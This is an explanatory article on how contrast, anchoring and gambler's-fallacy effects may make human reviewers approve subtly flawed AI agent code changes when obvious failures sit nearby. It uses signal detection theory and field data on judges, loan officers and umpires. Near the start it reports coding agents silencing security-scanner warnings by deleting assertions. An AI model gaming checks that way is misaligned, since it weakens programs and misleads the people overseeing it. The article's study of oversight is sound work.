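# Contrast and decoy effects when people review batches of AI proposals

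## How can one AI proposal change the verdict on another?

Contrast and decoy effects occur when people judge something differently because of the other things they judge along with it. Psychologists have found these effects in ratings of faces, estimates of prices and choices between products. They matter for AI oversight because a person who checks an AI system's work often approves or rejects many outputs in one sitting. Many software developers, for example, now use coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and write changes to a program with little supervision. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes developers who run several agent sessions at once, and presents a control panel for these sessions. People who tried it kept up with their agents more easily, but did not necessarily feel more confident about verifying what the agents had produced.

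Suppose a developer opens a batch of eight code changes from one agent. Three are clearly bad: one does not run, one deletes a file the program needs, and one makes a change nobody requested. The developer rejects these within seconds. Four are good. The eighth tidies up a payment function, reads well and passes every test, but it also removes the line that rejected negative amounts.

Agents sometimes silence a security warning by deleting the code that triggered it. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 438 proposals in which agents restructured Python code, 73.5% of which the projects' maintainers accepted. A common security scanner warns about assertions, lines that halt a program when a stated condition fails, because Python can skip them in some settings. Deleting an assertion does no harm if it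 was redundant, but it weakens the program if the assertion protected something important. In 100 hand-checked cases where warnings had dropped sharply, they counted 16 deletions of assertions and only four replacements with a proper check.

The three broken changes are *obvious failures*, outputs so bad that nearly every reviewer rejects them immediately. The payment change is a *flawed item* because it looks acceptable but has a defect that should lead to rejection. Approving it would be a *false approval*. The four good changes are *sound items*.

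Flawed items are common enough to worry about. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls code "plausible but wrong" if it passes a benchmark's tests but fails stronger ones. It reports that 18.6% of the agent-written patches that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. Deciding which items are flawed takes judgement, though. When the researchers rechecked the labels on 90 patches, they changed eleven. For 32 of the 55 patches they finally labelled wrong, the original request may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

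### More often than what?

The hypothesis is that a reviewer approves the same flawed item more often when reviewing it alongside obvious failures. Both "same" and "more often" need careful definitions.

Testing whether neighbouring proposals change a verdict requires keeping the flawed item the same, because bad outputs cluster. A hard task may lead an agent to produce both obvious failures and unusually subtle flaws in one batch. If reviewers approve more flawed items in such batches, the reason could be that the flaws are harder to spot. An experiment can rule out this explanation by assigning the item's neighbours at random.

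"More often" has at least three possible baselines: the flawed item reviewed alone, after a sound item, or after another flawed item. The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. In a hypothetical example, reviewers approve the payment change 16% of the time when they see it alone, 21% of the time after an obvious failure and 26% of the time after a sound change. The obvious failure then raises false approvals by five percentage points compared with showing the item alone, but lowers them by five compared with showing it after a sound change.

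Each baseline also changes something besides the neighbour's quality. A reviewer who sees one item alone is fresher than a reviewer in the middle of a batch and has had no chance to settle into a standard, so this comparison measures the effect of having any neighbour at all. Replacing the obvious failure with a sound item keeps the workload closer to equal. But the reviewer will usually have approved the sound item and rejected the failure, so a habit of alternating between yes and no would look like an effect of quality. If another flawed item replaces the failure, both neighbours deserve rejection and differ mainly in how obvious the defect is, but reviewers will miss some of those defects, so their previous decisions will still vary.

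The useful baseline is the same queue without obvious failures when deciding whether to filter them out before a person sees them. In the example, that queue has five changes instead of eight, and the payment change appears among sound ones.

An experiment on grocery shopping shows that people's ratings depend on the baseline they compare against. Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist (2026), in *Out of sight, out of mind?*, showed 92 people sequences of five or ten products, one at a time. One product in each sequence carried either a green eco-friendly label or a red label for a high carbon footprint. In half of the trials, a cue told participants to discard the labelled product, and they then rated the environmental friendliness of the remaining basket from 1 to 9. Baskets scored higher after a discarded red product than after a discarded green one, by 0.30 points when the labelled product came first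 and 0.39 when it came last.

This is close to what the developer does when throwing out three broken changes and then looking at the rest. But every sequence contained a labelled product, so the study had no neutral condition for comparison. The discarded red product may have made the basket look better, the discarded green product may have made it look worse, or both. The participants also discarded products on instruction and rated the basket as a whole, whereas a reviewer decides what to discard and judges each item.

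Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call a grader "separable" if its verdict on an item never depends on what else is in the batch. Such a grader would show no contrast, decoy or other batch effects. They tested whether language models are separable on two tasks, spotting harmful comments and marking short answers. Moving items to a new random batch of 25 changed 11–22% of the decisions of five small models. The models' overall ability to rank items in line with human labels hardly changed, so a check of aggregate accuracy would have missed most of this. Human reviewers may behave quite differently, but the same design can be used to study them. Xie and Alanwar varied which items shared the batch, the order of those items and the position of the item under review, and estimated the contribution of each. A study that only moves the obvious failures to the front of a queue changes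 the order and the position together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Three layouts and four effects

Reviewers see batches in three layouts. In a sequence, the reviewer judges each item before seeing the next. In a list, the reviewer sees all the items together but judges each one separately, so the developer could approve all eight changes or none. In a pick-one display, the reviewer chooses one of several answers to the same request, such as four versions of a function.

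In a sequence or a list, the reviewer can reject everything, so an approval means that the item met whatever standard the reviewer was applying. A pick-one display does not allow this unless it includes a "none of these" option. Without that option, someone choosing between three broken versions and a flawed one will sensibly take the flawed one, so a higher share for the flawed version is weak evidence that the reviewer's standard has slipped.

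Four effects could link the verdict on one item to the presence of another:

- A *contrast effect* is a judgement pushed away from the quality of the surrounding items. The payment change looks better because the changes around it are broken.
- *Assimilation* is a judgement pulled towards the quality of the surrounding items. The payment change looks worse in the same company.
- *Anchoring* is a judgement that stays too close to a value considered earlier, such as the score that the reviewer gave to the previous item.
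- The *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, is a rise in the share of people who choose an option when a similar but inferior option joins the set. If one version of a function is fast but uses a lot of memory and another is slow but uses little, a third version that is slightly slower than the fast one and uses even more memory may draw choices to the fast one.

Only a contrast effect directly predicts the hypothesis. Assimilation predicts the reverse, as does anchoring if the earlier value is a low score for a broken change. The decoy effect concerns the share of choices each option gets, so it applies to displays where reviewers pick one proposal. Evidence for it may not apply to a queue where each proposal gets a separate yes or no.

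The layout seems to influence which way a judgement moves. Skog and colleagues review earlier work in which a face looked more attractive in a sequence of mostly unattractive faces, but less attractive when unattractive faces surrounded it on the same screen. Showing items in sequence tends to produce contrast and showing them together tends to produce assimilation, but there are exceptions. Gymnastics judging is sequential, yet *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites research in which scores moved towards the previous performance if the judges believed that the two gymnasts shared a nationality, and away from it if they believed otherwise.

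Two of these effects can also operate at once. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, asked students to rate the attractiveness of male faces, one by one, on a scale from 1 to 8. A separate group's earlier ratings of the same faces provided a baseline value for each face. Using data from 25 participants, the researchers estimated how much each rating depended on the previous face's baseline value and on the participant's own rating of that face. Ratings moved away from the previous face's baseline value, which is a contrast effect. They also moved towards the participant's previous rating, an "assimilative" effect that the researchers attribute to anchoring.

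When the previous face was one point less attractive, contrast raised the next rating by about 0.23 points on average. But participants also rated that previous face about 1.09 points lower, and each point lower reduced the next rating by about 0.21, or roughly 0.23 points in total, so the two effects almost cancelled. A study that only compared ratings after attractive and unattractive faces might have found no difference and concluded that the previous face did not matter. The hypothesis about review queues concerns the net effect, so a well-documented contrast effect is not enough to establish it.

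### The threshold and the ability to tell good from bad

Obvious failures may make a reviewer approve more flawed items. Whether that is a loss depends on what happens to the sound items, and signal detection theory can be used to track both. The theory treats every decision as a judgment based on noisy evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains it for a general reader, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs.

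In this picture, a reviewer forms an impression of each item's quality and approves the item if the impression exceeds some level c, the *approval threshold*. Impressions are noisy, so a flawed item may look good or a sound one suspicious, and some errors occur wherever the threshold lies. *Discrimination* is how well the reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, whatever the threshold. It is usually measured by d′, the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound items, in units of the standard deviation of the noise.

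Suppose flawed items average 0 on the scale of perceived quality and sound items average 1.5, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. When the threshold c is 1, a flawed item passes only if it looks at least one standard deviation better than the average flawed item, which happens 16% of the time. A sound item passes unless it looks more than half a standard deviation worse than the average sound item, so 69% pass. If the threshold falls to 0.8, the pass rate rises to 21% for flawed items and 76% for sound items.

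| Case | Threshold | Flawed items approved | Sound items approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 16% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Lower threshold | 0.8 | 21% | 76% | 1.5 |
| Only flawed items look better, by 0.2 | 1.0 | 21% | 69% | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, false approvals reach 21% for a different reason. After three changes that do not work, a reviewer might start checking only whether the code runs. Flawed items would then look better, while sound items would look the same. False approvals rise as much as in the row above, but no more good work is approved, because discrimination has fallen. Someone who counted only the approvals of flawed items could not tell the two cases apart. Wixted describes testing items of only one kind as a surprisingly common mistake in research. Shen and colleagues avoid it in their study of AI code reviewers by reporting both the share of wrong patches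 accepted and the share of correct patches rejected.

d′ is the approval rate for sound items minus the approval rate for flawed items, with both rates expressed as standard deviations from the mean. It is 1.5 at both the starting point, 0.5 − (−1.0), and the lower threshold, 0.7 − (−0.8). This method cannot show why approvals rose, because the approval rates would be the same whether the reviewer lowered the threshold by 0.2 or bad proposals in the batch made every other item look 0.2 better.

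The two quantities can respond to different things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee AI recommendations, starts from rival predictions about the effect of showing the overseer a long record of the steps behind a recommendation. A convincing record might make errors harder to catch, which would lower discrimination. Or the additional steps might make the overseer more doubtful, so that it rejects more recommendations, both sound and flawed.

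A plain accuracy score doesn't separate a reviewer's discrimination from their threshold. Wixted describes two people with equal discrimination who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test, only because one of them says yes more readily. In the batch of eight, the score even changes in a misleading direction. The reviewer rejects the three obvious failures at either threshold, and those decisions count as correct. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.8 then raises the expected accuracy for the whole batch from 83% to 85%, while the chance of approving the payment change goes up by a third.

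Whether the lower threshold is worse depends on how serious the errors are. With four sound changes and one flawed one per batch, it lets through about 0.27 more sound changes and about 0.05 more flawed ones, or roughly five extra sound changes for each extra flawed one. The developer comes out ahead if the harm from a false approval is less than five times the benefit of approving one more sound change. That is probably true when the flaw is a clumsy variable name, but probably not when a payment function has lost its safety check.

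## Why would a bad item make the next one look better, or worse?

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could connect a verdict to what came before it. In some, the reviewer responds to the quality of the other items, and in others to having just approved or rejected something. The distinction matters to anyone building a queue, because an obviously broken item should affect the next verdict more than a subtly flawed one if reviewers respond to quality, but rejecting either should have the same effect if they respond to having just said no.

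### Judging an item against the whole batch

In 1947 the psychologist Harry Helson proposed *adaptation level* theory, an early mathematical account of how context affects judgement. According to the theory, people average all the relevant things they have encountered, and this average feels neutral to them. They then judge each new thing by how far it lies above or below that average. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes the theory alongside five rivals.

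Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and a batch contains items at 55, 60, 75 and 80. If the batch average of 67.5 is the neutral point, the flawed item at 60 is 7.5 points below neutral. Adding two obvious failures, at 5 and 10, creates a contrast effect by lowering the average to 47.5, which puts the same flawed item 12.5 points above neutral.

Helson's average also includes what people remember from before the session. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe a study in which people of different ages said when an adult is "middle-aged". Children of about ten said 36 on average, and people in their seventies said about 49. A reviewer with long experience would likewise bring a standard from earlier work. If a remembered standard of 70 gets half the weight in the average, the two failures lower the neutral point by 10 points instead of 20.

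An average leaves out a lot about a batch, though. Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory* uses two other facts about an item: where it lies between the worst and best items, and how many items it beats. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives the formula as

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's place in the range, which is its distance from the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is the item's relative rank. If the worst of n items has rank 1 and the best has rank n, an item of rank r has F = (r − 1)/(n − 1). The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts compared with F.

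In the batch of four, the flawed item is 5 points above the worst item in a range of 25, so R = 0.20. It ranks second from the bottom of the four, so F = 1/3. With w = 0.5, J is 0.27. With the two failures added to the batch, the item is 55 points above the worst in a range of 75, so R = 0.73. It now ranks fourth from the bottom of the six, so F = 0.60. J rises to 0.67, even though the item itself is unchanged.

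| Quality of item | J in the batch of four | J with failures at 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 60 (flawed) | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reviewer who approved everything above 0.5 would reject the flawed item in the smaller batch and approve it in the larger one. The gap between the flawed item and the item at 75 also shrinks, from 0.47 to 0.20. The smaller gap could make the two items harder to tell apart if reviewers are imprecise about where items fall on this relative scale. If their errors come from misreading the code, compressing the scale afterwards adds no further errors.

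Most of the rise comes from the first failure, the item at 5. Adding it alone stretches the range as far as adding both failures does, and raises J to 0.62. The item at 10 then adds only 0.05, by improving the flawed item's rank. If the theory is right, a filter that removes most obvious failures but leaves one very bad one may do little to reduce this rise.

Experience should reduce this effect too. Suppose the reviewer remembers a terrible item at 0 and a perfect one at 100, and counts both as part of the batch. The range is then fixed, so only the rank can change. The two failures raise J from 0.50 to 0.59, a much smaller increase than from 0.27 to 0.67.

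The choice of w = 0.5 has some support. In one of Parducci's experiments, people won small sums of money and rated how satisfying each was from 1 to 7. The winnings averaged 14 cents in both conditions, but most sums lay near the top of the range in one and near the bottom in the other. The mean ratings were 4.5 and 3.4, respectively. With w = 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

For a review queue, the rating of a single middling item matters more than the mean. Parducci compiled ten comparisons from experiments on things such as money, the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, people rated an item near the middle lower when most of the other items were high than when most were low. The difference ranged from 11% to 42% of the full scale.

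Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the six theories by asking people how satisfied they would be with a salary, given what others earned for the same work. A salary's rank affected the ratings in ways that adaptation level theory could not explain. The highest and lowest salaries also affected the ratings, which a theory based on rank alone could not explain. Only range-frequency theory accounted for all the results.

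This is good evidence that ratings depend on range and rank, but the simple formula has no term for order. A reviewer who sees items one at a time cannot compare an item with failures that come later, so the formula is better suited to a list shown all at once, or to a sequence in which the failures come early.

### Comparing an item with one neighbour

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that anchoring happens because people start from a number they already have in mind and adjust it too little. A reviewer who has just given a broken change 1 out of 10 might start from that 1 and give the next change a 4, when a reviewer who hadn't seen the broken change would have given it a 6.

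Birnbaum and Rouvere point out that anchoring and adaptation level theory both involve averaging, but the two predict opposite effects of a bad item. In adaptation level theory, the bad item lowers the standard the reviewer uses to judge the next one, which makes the next one look better. In anchoring, it lowers the reviewer's rating of the next item directly.

The anchoring effect is robust, but the explanation that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon is in doubt. If it were right, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or about half the true length. High hints made the estimates about 1,570 km longer on average,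 but a time limit did not make the effect significantly stronger. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

In one of those studies, the anchoring effect disappeared when participants chose between two answers about the letters in a grid instead of giving a number. This was a single laboratory task, but it suggests that anchoring may matter less when reviewers only approve or reject than when they also assign scores.

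In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler offered a different explanation, called *selective accessibility*. When people consider whether something might match an anchor, they think of facts that suggest it does. Those facts are still easy to recall when they make their own estimate, so the estimate moves towards the anchor.

*Comparison processes in social judgment* (Mussweiler, 2003) extended this to comparisons in general. A person first forms a quick impression of whether two things are alike. If they seem alike, the person looks for further similarities, and the judgement of one moves towards the other. If they seem different, the person looks for differences, and the judgement moves away.

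If the payment change in the batch of eight follows a change that does not run at all, the developer may notice the difference, since the payment change runs, reads well and passes the tests. That should produce contrast. If it follows tidy code with a hidden defect, the developer may wonder whether it has the same problem, which should produce assimilation. An obvious failure is extreme, which favours contrast, but the same agent wrote both changes, perhaps for the same task, and that could make them seem alike. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction until someone measures how similar the items seem to reviewers.

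*Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023), a review that Mussweiler co-wrote, describes an attempt by Barker and Imhoff to find where assimilation turns into contrast. They showed people a neutral computer-generated face beside another face that varied from very low to very high on some trait. For extraversion, judgements of the neutral face moved towards the other face when the other face was within about one standard deviation of average, and away from it at greater distances. For trustworthiness, even extreme faces did not produce outright contrast, and for dominance there was no significant assimilation. Later studies traced these differences to the wording of the questions. All the shifts were small, at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

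Unkelbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of social comparison studies, which found mostly contrast and little assimilation. They object that it did not account for how extreme the comparisons were. If researchers tend to pick very different people or things to compare, they will find contrast more often than it occurs in ordinary life. This objection carries less weight for obvious failures, because they are extreme by definition.

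Röseler and colleagues consider the selective accessibility model of anchoring falsified. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a key result, which failed. But the model's prediction about similar and dissimilar neighbours could still be right, because a rival model makes much the same one.

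*Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) describes a rival model, inclusion/exclusion, in which the result depends on how people use the information that comes to mind. Assimilation occurs when they include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, and contrast occurs when they exclude it and use it as a standard of comparison. In earlier work, Schwarz and Bless reminded people of politicians involved in scandals, which lowered their trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in other, specific politicians. By the same logic, a broken change could lower a developer's opinion of the agent but raise their opinion of the next change.

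### Reacting to the last decision

The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that chance evens out over short runs, so that a coin is "due" to land on tails after several heads. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, apply it to people who decide cases one after another. Someone who has just rejected a case expects the next one to be better before looking at it. If the next case is hard to judge, that expectation can sway the decision.

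Signal detection theory can show how large the effect might be. As before, flawed items average 0 in perceived quality and sound items 1.5. Suppose the reviewer considers the two kinds of error equally bad and believes that the next item has a probability p of being sound. The reviewer makes the fewest errors, if that belief is right, by approving whenever perceived quality exceeds

c = 0.75 − ln(p/(1 − p))/1.5

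With p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 and 23% of flawed items pass. If a rejection leads the reviewer to raise p to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.48 and 32% of flawed items pass. The share of sound items that pass also rises, from 77% to 85%, and discrimination stays the same. The reviewer would still reject an obvious failure, so the harm from the mistaken belief comes from flawed items that look acceptable.

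After rejecting a bad item, a reviewer is sometimes right to think the next one is less likely to be bad. If the reviewer knows that exactly four of eight items are bad, rejecting one of them lowers the chance that the next is bad from 50% to 43%. The same belief is a fallacy if the items are independent of one another. If bad outputs come in clusters, a rejection should make the reviewer more suspicious of the next item.

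The gambler's fallacy and contrast can lead to identical decisions, but the fallacy creates an expectation before the next item appears, while contrast arises from comparing the two items afterwards. One way to tell them apart is to test whether a terrible item helps its successor more than a mediocre one, as it should under contrast but not under the simple fallacy, where only the rejection counts. In asylum and loan decisions, Chen and colleagues found that the previous case's quality had no detectable influence once they accounted for the previous decision. This favours the fallacy, but they may have measured quality too imprecisely to detect contrast.

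Reviewers might also set themselves a *quota*. A developer who feels that about half of an agent's changes should be approved may become more lenient after a run of rejections. The developer's leniency should then depend on how many items they have approved so far, regardless of order. But Chen and colleagues found that the most recent decision had an effect even when the share of recent approvals was the same. A quota could explain that only if people forgot everything before their last decision.

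Another possibility is that the reviewer is still learning what standard to apply. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) models an evaluator who scores each item by its rank among the items so far. If items arrive in random order, the best estimate of an item's final percentile is r/(t + 1), where t is the number of items seen, including this one, and r is its rank from the bottom. The first item gets 0.5 regardless of its quality. The flawed item gets 0.75 if it comes third after two obvious failures, and 0.25 if it comes third after two better items. This kind of rule minimizes squared error when the goal is to report final ranks, but it would be a poor way to decide whether code is safe to use.

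Wang and Pananjady's crowdsourcing experiments supported the idea that people score items relative to earlier ones. They expect the bias to be smaller in evaluators who already know the pool. Chen and colleagues doubt that learning explains their own results, because the people they studied had long experience and the baseball umpires among them had an official strike zone. Developers often have less to go on, since even an experienced reviewer may not know what a new version of an agent typically produces.

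Finally, a reviewer who has just turned something down may feel that they have *already shown vigilance* and can relax. This idea has the least direct evidence behind it. The closest idea in Chen and colleagues' paper is that people want to alternate between being "mean" and being "nice". They consider this unlikely for the loan officers in an experiment, who knew that their decisions affected no real applicants. That argument doesn't rule out the vigilance explanation, because a reviewer can feel they have been careful enough even when no applicant is affected. Comparing decisions made after catching a subtle bug with those made after rejecting code that doesn't run would help separate this explanation from contrast. The subtle bug should give a reviewer more reason to feel vigilant, whereas contrast should be stronger after the broken code.

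Among the mechanisms in which a reviewer's earlier decisions affect later ones, the gambler's fallacy has the best support from field evidence, although contrast is still a possible explanation. Learning is plausible for reviewers who are new to a task. Quotas fit the evidence poorly where nobody has imposed one, but they deserve more attention in workplaces that track approval rates.

### Does the item look better, or only get a better score?

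People call a dog large and a horse small even when the horse is bigger, because they compare each animal with others of its kind. Rating scales can work the same way. Someone who gives the payment change 3 out of 10 among good changes and 7 out of 10 among broken ones may have the same opinion of the code both times. The scores may just mean "near the bottom of this batch" and "near the top of this batch".

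This problem may not affect yes-or-no verdicts, because their consequences do not depend on the batch. If the developer approves the payment change, the program will accept negative amounts, however bad the other changes were. A developer who asks whether the code is safe to merge can answer no in both batches and still rate it very differently in each. So an experiment that finds contrast in ratings does not establish that approvals would show it too. Parducci distinguishes the pleasure people report from the choices they would make, but notes that the surroundings can affect both.

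Decisions to approve or reject may still be influenced by the previous item, because "acceptable" can be as relative a word as "large". Approving and rejecting would then be a rating scale with two points. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater tested judgements with only two possible answers. Ten students heard tones from a set of ten, each 1% higher in frequency than the one below, and learned to put the lower five in one category and the upper five in the other. The boundary stayed fixed, and the students saw the correct answer after every response.

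Even so, people classified tone 5, at the top of the low category, less accurately after tone 1 than after tone 10. In a review queue, tone 1 would correspond to an obvious failure and tone 5 to a flawed item that people mistake for a good one. The researchers found no sign on the other tones that participants simply liked to alternate their answers. They repeated the experiment with shapes and got an effect about half as large. Both experiments compared responses after one extreme item with responses after the other, so neither shows how much of the difference came from the bad item.

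To explain the result, they considered a listener who has no sense of absolute pitch and only notices the change from one tone to the next. Unless the direction of the change determines the answer, this listener repeats the previous correct answer with probability e^(−ks²), where s is the number of steps between the tones and k is a constant. With the best value of k, the listener gets 85% of the tones right, but misclassifies tone 5 about 96% of the time when it follows tone 1. The actual effects were smaller, which suggests that participants either had some sense of the absolute values or compared each tone with more than one earlier tone.

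Stewart and colleagues also note that people's answers move towards the previous tone when they have to give each tone its own number, but away from it when they sort tones into two categories. If approving and rejecting works like sorting tones, it may lack the assimilation that cancelled the contrast in Huang and colleagues' face ratings, and an obvious failure could have a larger net effect on verdicts than on scores. Results with tones can't settle whether this happens with code, which gives reviewers far more information than pitch does.

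Other work suggests that surrounding items can change how people perceive an item, as well as how they label it. Jones, Love and Maddox separated the two effects in a category-learning experiment. People's perception of the current item shifted away from the previous one, while feedback on the previous item biased their responses differently depending on how similar the two items were. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that changing the mix of colours altered how similar they looked, even when people didn't have to name or sort them.

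### What would weaken each effect?

Two simple remedies should also affect the mechanisms differently. One is a delay, which puts time or unrelated work between the failure and the next item. The other is a fixed standard, a set of written criteria or reference examples that stays the same from batch to batch.

Delay should help where the effect depends on a fresh memory of the previous item. Chen and colleagues found that decisions alternated more when cases came close together in time. Delay should do little about a quota, because the count carries over, or about a low standard that the reviewer has already learned. It also has to come before the reviewer sees the next item, because waiting between reading an item and judging it may leave the distortion in place. In *How many calories were in those hamburgers again*, the spread of surrounding values biased people's later recall of the values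 themselves.

A fixed standard should work best against mechanisms that lead reviewers to judge each item by comparison with others in the batch. It protects less against the gambler's fallacy, since a reviewer can know what counts as a defect and still expect the next item to have none. The entries below are predictions from the theories, and most have not been tested directly in review work.

| Mechanism | What the reviewer reacts to | Next item after an obvious failure | Weaker after a delay? | Weaker with a fixed standard? |
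|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | Average quality of items seen and remembered | Looks better | Yes, as the failure fades | Yes |
| Range-frequency | Worst and best items, and rank | Looks better | Yes, unless the failure is memorable | Yes, if examples cover the full range |
| Anchoring | A value considered earlier, such as the last score | Scores worse | Probably | Partly |
| Selective accessibility | Similarity to the neighbour | Better if they seem different, worse if alike | Probably | Yes, if it replaces the neighbour as the comparison |
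| Gambler's fallacy | The last decision, or a run of them | More likely to pass | Yes | Partly, if it makes defects clearer |
| Quota | Share approved so far | More likely to pass | Little | Yes, if it replaces the target |
| Learning the bar | Earlier items, and how many have passed | More likely to pass | Little | Yes |
| Vigilance already shown | Having just caught something | More likely to pass | Probably | Little |

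## Are judges, loan officers and umpires more lenient after a rejection?

Yes, they are slightly more lenient after a rejection than after an approval. Chen and colleagues studied asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. All three groups tended to decide a case the opposite way from the previous one, whatever its merits. Statisticians call this pattern *negative autocorrelation*.

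### Measuring the effect of the previous decision

The researchers fitted the same basic equation to all three sets of data:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error

Yₜ is 1 if the person approves case t and 0 if not, and Yₜ₋₁ is the same for the previous case. β₁ is how much the chance of approving the current case changes when the previous case was approved rather than rejected. It should be zero if cases arrive in random order and people judge each one on its merits. A β₁ of −0.03 means an approval is three percentage points less likely after an approval than after a rejection.

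Differences between decision-makers can hide such an effect. In New York, some asylum judges granted fewer than 10% of their cases and others more than 80%. If we pool the decisions of two judges with equal caseloads who ignore the previous case, one granting 10% and the other 80%, any grant probably came from the lenient judge, who will probably grant the next case too. The chance of a grant is therefore 72% after a grant and 23% after a denial, which makes β₁ about +0.5. An upward bias of that size would outweigh a real effect of a few points.

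The usual remedy is a *fixed effect*, a separate baseline for each person, estimated from all of that person's decisions. But this biases β₁ downwards, because the baseline includes the decisions under study. Suppose an officer approves four of six loans, in random order. If one decision is an approval, three of the other five are approvals, or 60%. If it is a rejection, four of the other five are approvals, or 80%. This gives a β₁ of −0.2, so the officer appears to alternate even though the order is random. The bias shrinks as decisions accumulate, but it is still about one percentage point for someone with 100 decisions.

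Chen and colleagues therefore left fixed effects out of their main estimates. Instead, they controlled for each judge's or loan officer's approval rate in other cases. Umpires call strikes at nearly identical rates, so this mattered less for them. Adding fixed effects made the estimates somewhat more negative, as expected.

The method also requires that good and bad cases do not alternate on their own. US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and each judge generally hears them in order of arrival. A war may bring a surge of strong claims, but this would put similar cases next to each other, raising β₁ and hiding any alternation in decisions. The loan data came from an experiment by other economists, who gave officers six old applications at a time in random order.

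Most of those sets of six contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this would have had good reason to alternate. But the experimenters had told officers that the loans came from a large pool, and officers with more to gain from spotting the pattern alternated less.

In baseball, the umpire judges whether a pitch crossed the *strike zone*, an area over home plate between the batter's knees and chest. A camera system records where each pitch went, so the researchers could control for its location, speed and spin. Pitches do not arrive in random order. Slides from 2015 by Chen and colleagues show that pitchers were 1.7 percentage points more likely to throw into the zone after a called strike, which should also have made alternation harder to find.

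### How large the effect is

Across 150,357 asylum decisions, the 357 judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous case than after denying it. The previous case can have little effect on judges who grant or deny nearly every application from certain nationalities, and without them the gap was 1.1 points. It rose to 1.6 points when both cases fell on the same day, and to 3.3 when the two applicants had also come to court by the same route, either by applying themselves or after the government had detained them. In this last sample, the gap was 6.8 points for judges with grant rates between 30% and 70%.

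To find how many decisions would have gone the other way without the bias, Chen and colleagues assume that it leaves the overall approval rate, a, unchanged. Ignoring the controls, the chance of approval is β₀ after a rejection and β₀ + β₁ after an approval. For these to average out at a, β₀ must equal a(1 − β₁). The chance of approval is then too high by −aβ₁ after a rejection and too low by −(1 − a)β₁ after an approval. Rejections are a share 1 − a of previous decisions and approvals a share a, so the share of decisions reversed is

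R = −2β₁a(1 − a)

For a judge who grants half of all cases, with β₁ = −0.033, the chance of a grant is 51.65% after a denial and 48.35% after a grant. R is 2 × 0.033 × 0.25 = 1.65%, or about one decision in 60. With the 6.8-point gap, R would be about one in 30.

The data establish only the gap between decisions after a denial and decisions after a grant. The even split between leniency and severity comes from the assumption about the overall rate. Judges may become stricter after a grant and be unaffected by a denial. The first loan in each session has no predecessor and could have served as a neutral comparison, but the researchers excluded those decisions. So the result supports the hypothesis about review queues when the alternative to an obvious failure is an item the reviewer would approve, but it doesn't show whether an obvious failure is worse than no previous item.

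The loan officers showed the largest effect. Some of the 188 officers worked for *flat pay*, earning 20 rupees for each loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. On flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one, which corresponds to reversing 2.6% of decisions. Among officers who usually approved between 30% and 70% of loans, the gap was 23 points, which corresponds to reversing 9% of decisions.

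A reversal can also turn a wrong decision into a right one. If the bias reverses right and wrong decisions equally often, the loss of accuracy is

M = (2γ − 1)R / (1 − 2R)

where γ is the share of decisions that are correct. Loan officers were right about 65% of the time, so reversing 9% of their decisions would lower accuracy by about 3 points. A more accurate group would lose more from the same number of reversals, because more of the reversed decisions would have been right.

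The baseball data contain about 1.5 million *called pitches*, where the batter did not swing and the umpire had to call a ball or a strike. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call was a strike, and 1.5 percentage points less likely if the two calls were on consecutive pitches. Because the analysis controls for whether the pitch was in the strike zone, these figures reflect mistakes.

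### Borderline items after obvious ones

In the batch of eight code changes, the flawed payment change is hard to judge and the broken changes are easy. The closest parallel is in baseball, where a called strike corresponds to an approval. The gap was 3.5 points when the current pitch passed within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, but only 0.2 points when it was near the centre of the zone or at least six inches outside it. By analogy, the previous verdict should hardly affect how a developer judges code that does not run, but it could affect how they judge the payment change.

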